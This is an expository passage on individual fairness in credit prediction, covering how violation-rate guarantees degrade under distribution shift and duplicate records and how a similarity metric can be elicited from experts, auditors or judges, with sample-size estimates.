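Suppose the lender's metric is right, but next year's applicants differ from those in its records. If no type of person becomes more than w times as common, a predictor with a violation rate of at most α in the old population has a rate of at most w²α in the new one. Write p(x) and q(x) for the old and new shares of applicants of type x. Then

$$\sum_{x,x'\ \text{violating}} q(x)\,q(x')\ \le\ w^2\sum_{x,x'\ \text{violating}} p(x)\,p(x')\ \le\ w^2\alpha.$$

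w is squared because both members of a pair may belong to types that have become more common. With α = 1%, the limit is 4% for w = 2, 9% for w = 3 and 100% for w = 10.

The violation rate can reach this limit exactly. The earlier rule that approved or refused newcomers to credit by date of birth violated the condition on 0.5% of pairs when newcomers made up 10% of applicants. If an advertising campaign raises their share to 30%, the rate becomes 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 4.5%, nine times as high. In the extreme case, the small group becomes the whole population, so w = 1/p and the limit is α/p², the same as for comparisons within the group.

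Other guarantees respond differently:

- Uniform individual fairness, which compares each person with the worst-treated similar person, loses only a factor of w if the set of permitted neighbours stays the same, because the population determines only the first person.
- Perfect fairness by construction, as with McShane's formula, does not depend on the population at all.
- A recession that changes who repays, but not who applies, can ruin accuracy while leaving every violation rate unchanged.

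The records may be unrepresentative from the start. If they cover only people the lender approved, they under-represent those it tended to refuse. Suppose the old rule approved half of all applicants and gave each applicant at least a 25% chance of approval. Then no type is more than 0.5/0.25 = 2 times as common among applicants as in the records, and the limit is 4α. If the old rule never approved certain people, w is infinite and there is no guarantee for them.

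The easiest remedy is to test again on the first few hundred applicants after a campaign begins. If the lender knows in advance how common each type will be, it can also resample its old records, keeping each person with probability q(x)/(w·p(x)). This keeps one person in w on average, and the remaining records are independent draws from the new population.

### Repeated and linked applicants

The i.i.d. assumption also fails if some records depend on others. If each applicant filed the same form five times, 5,000 records would come from only 1,000 people. The lender would calculate an error of 2.4 percentage points from 2,500 pairs, but the correct figure, based on 500 independent pairs, is 5.5 points.

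Duplicates can also invalidate a held-out test, because the same person may appear in both the training data and the held-out data. The lender therefore has to split its data by person, so that all of someone's applications are in the same set.

Links between different people cause a similar problem. An audit can safely pair applicants in order of arrival if they are independent, but spouses often apply together. The audit would then compare many people with their own spouses, who may be unusually similar, and measure the wrong rate. Keeping one random applicant per household restores independence if households are independent, but under-represents people from large households. If the average household has two applicants and the largest has four, the resulting w is 2.

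### What a known metric provides

Rothblum and Yona's uniform convergence theorem does not require full knowledge of the metric d, only the distances between the matched pairs in the sample. For linear predictors with ten features, the rounding argument needs about 2,050 pairs, so a panel that stated exact distances for those pairs could replace a formula for d. The lender still needs the formula to search invented forms or extend fair predictions to new people, because both require distances for people outside the sample.

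Human experts rarely give exact distances. Kim and colleagues assume that each expert score equals the right distance only on average. If two applicants' probabilities differ by 0.3 and an expert puts their distance at 0.2, the lender can't tell whether the pair is a violation or the expert made a mistake. These mistakes average out over many pairs, which is why Kim and colleagues limit the average difference over each set of pairs in a list.

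The number of scores Kim and colleagues need grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets on the list. For a million sets that each contain at least 1% of pairs, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, they need about 170,000 scores, ignoring constants and smaller factors. They prove that some logarithmic dependence is unavoidable. With fewer scores, a learner that guarantees this kind of fairness may predict little better than one without access to the metric.

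Bechavod and colleagues use an auditor who reports violations but does not have to give any numbers. In each round, a few applicants arrive, the lender assigns probabilities, and the auditor reports one pair whose treatment differs by more than d(x,x') + γ, if one exists. The lender then adds copies of the two applicants to its training data, labelling the better-treated one as a defaulter and the worse-treated one as a repayer. Running an ordinary online learning algorithm on this data pushes their probabilities together. Over T rounds, the number of rounds with a reported violation is of order √T. This holds for any sequence of applicants, so this part of the result does not need i.i.d. data.

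If applicants are independent draws, the average of the T rules is also fair to new people. Let S be the sum of the rules' violation rates, which is also of order √T. The average rule's predictions for a pair can differ by more than d(x,x') + γ + q/T only if at least q of the T rules violate the condition on that pair. The share of such pairs is at most S/q. Choosing q = T^(3/4) makes both the extra slack, q/T, and the bound on the violation rate, S/q, of order T^(−1/4).

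Bringing both down to λ therefore takes on the order of 1/λ⁴ rounds, the same dependence on λ as in Rothblum and Yona's theorem with equal tolerances, but with much larger constants. With λ = 0.1, 95% confidence, two applicants per round, mixtures of a thousand yes-or-no rules, and a benchmark with 0.1 less slack than the auditor's threshold, the published bounds require about 75 million rounds, or 150 million applicants. When the metric is known, the ramp argument with sharper constants requires about 1.1 million people.

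The result also assumes that, in rounds without a violation, at least one policy that is fair in every round is as accurate as the learner. Otherwise the learner's extra accuracy in those rounds could offset many violations in other rounds. Bechavod and colleagues made this assumption explicit in January 2022, after finding an error in an earlier proof. They expect it to be reasonable when the rounds resemble one another. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) continues this work with more efficient algorithms, including some for learners with only partial information.

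Another approach is to reconstruct a metric from a person's judgments. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) assumes a fair-minded arbiter who can say which of two people is closer to a third and can occasionally state a distance. The method fixes a reference person r and sets d(x,y) = |d\*(r,x) − d\*(r,y)|, where d\* is the arbiter's metric. This never exceeds d\*(x,y), by the triangle inequality.

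The arbiter ranks everyone by distance from r through comparisons, then gives a few numerical distances that put the ranking on a scale. For 5,000 people and an error of 0.05, this takes about 61,000 comparisons and a few dozen distances, ignoring constants, instead of a distance for each of the 12.5 million pairs. A rule that is (α, γ)-fair under the resulting metric is (α, γ + 0.05)-fair under the right one.

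Reconstructing distances from a single reference person r loses accuracy. If r has a score of 700, applicants with scores of 660 and 740 are both 0.2 away, so the reconstructed distance between them is zero and the lender must treat them alike, although the right distance is 0.4. Ilvento adds more reference people and uses the largest of the resulting distances for each pair. Extending the metric to new people also requires assuming that an algorithm can learn to recognise who lies within a given distance of a reference person.

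*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) replaces the metric with people's judgements about pairs of individuals. Judges say whether the two should receive the same treatment, whether one should be treated at least as well as the other, or whether neither constraint applies. Their answers may contradict one another. The learner limits the average amount by which its predictions break these constraints beyond a slack γ, weighting each constraint by the share of judges who want it.

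The Rademacher bound applies directly, as it does to the ℓ1 fairness loss. For mixtures of a thousand rules, it gives an error of at most 0.1 with about 7,700 independent judged pairs. The ℓ1 loss under a known metric needs the same number of pairs, but the lender can calculate the distances without asking anyone.

| Work | Feedback | Guarantee | Cost, up to constants and smaller factors |
|---|---|---|---|
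| Rothblum and Yona | Formula for d | Few violations among random pairs | No queries; 1/(ε_α²ε_γ²) people for linear predictors |
| Kim and colleagues | Noisy distances for random pairs | Average difference at most average distance plus τ on each listed set | ln(number of sets/δ)/(sτ²) scores, if each set has at least a share s of pairs |
| Bechavod and colleagues | At most one reported violation per round | (λ, γ + λ)-approximate metric fairness | 1/λ⁴ rounds |
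| Ilvento | Comparisons and a few distances | A metric that overestimates by at most a | N ln N comparisons and max{1/a, ln N} distances for N people and one reference person |
| Jung and colleagues | Judgments about who should be treated as well as whom | Small average excess, weighted by the judges | 1/ε² judged pairs for an error of ε |

### Does a fully known metric ever exist?

Critics object that for most decisions nobody has a metric to give the learner. Yurochkin and colleagues acknowledge that others have dismissed individual fairness as impractical for this reason, and Ilvento calls the need for a metric the most significant barrier to using it. Bechavod and colleagues add that people's judgments of similarity may not fit any metric. This undermines Ilvento's construction but not Rothblum and Yona's theorem, which does not require the triangle inequality.

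Defenders reply that a metric need not settle every case. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that people agree about fairness more often than they disagree, and want a metric to record what they agree on, so that a model at least avoids the biases everyone recognises. The error calculation partly supports this reply, because a metric that does not restrict disputed pairs still protects the undisputed ones. But if those who want stricter treatment are right, the disputed pairs count towards β.

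Ilvento argues that people can often recognise fairness without being able to describe it, so asking them to judge particular cases is more realistic than asking them for a formula. Kim and colleagues suggest combining metrics, for example a credit score with a second measure that treats the top applicants of every group alike. That would partly correct a biased score, though someone still has to choose how much weight each metric gets.

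The evidence on whether people agree about fairness is mixed. Jung and colleagues asked 43 people about pairs of defendants in the COMPAS data. Their views of fairness varied widely, as did the extent to which those views conflicted with accurate prediction. But a small fraction of the fairness constraints caused most of that conflict.

Shah also used COMPAS and collected judgments of similarity and tolerance separately. Ten annotators judged 500 pairs of defendants in each of two populations. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.55 for African-American defendants and 0.51 for white defendants. Shah fitted a metric to the majority answers, then asked 60 other people whether particular gaps in risk scores were acceptable between similar defendants. The median tolerance was 0.039 among 30 Black respondents and 0.063 among 30 white respondents, but the study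 did not establish a real difference between the two groups. Individuals differed much more than the groups did. By a stricter measure, the middle half of the Black respondents had tolerances from 0.02 to 0.10.

Uncertainty about tolerances is easier to handle than uncertainty about who is comparable. In Shah's setting, an error of at most η in every tolerance changes the largest score movement needed for a repair by at most (n − 1)η/2 for n people, which can still be large for a long chain of similar people. But if a small error in the metric changes whether a pair counts as comparable, it adds or removes the whole constraint on that pair. Scores of 0 and 1 may then each need to move by almost half the scale, or not at all.

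In Shah's experiments, training with the elicited tolerances, which were stricter than 0.10, reduced the violation rate from 22.1% to 3.4%, while accuracy fell only from 68.1% to 67.2%. Shah also found that shrinking every score towards 0.5 by a factor of ten removed all observed violations. This made the scores much less informative as probabilities, but each score stayed on the same side of the 0.5 threshold, so no yes-or-no decision changed and accuracy stayed at 68.1%. A lender that approves everyone above 0.5 could therefore satisfy a tolerance on scores while giving similar applicants opposite answers, so the regulator has to apply the tolerance to the probability of approval.
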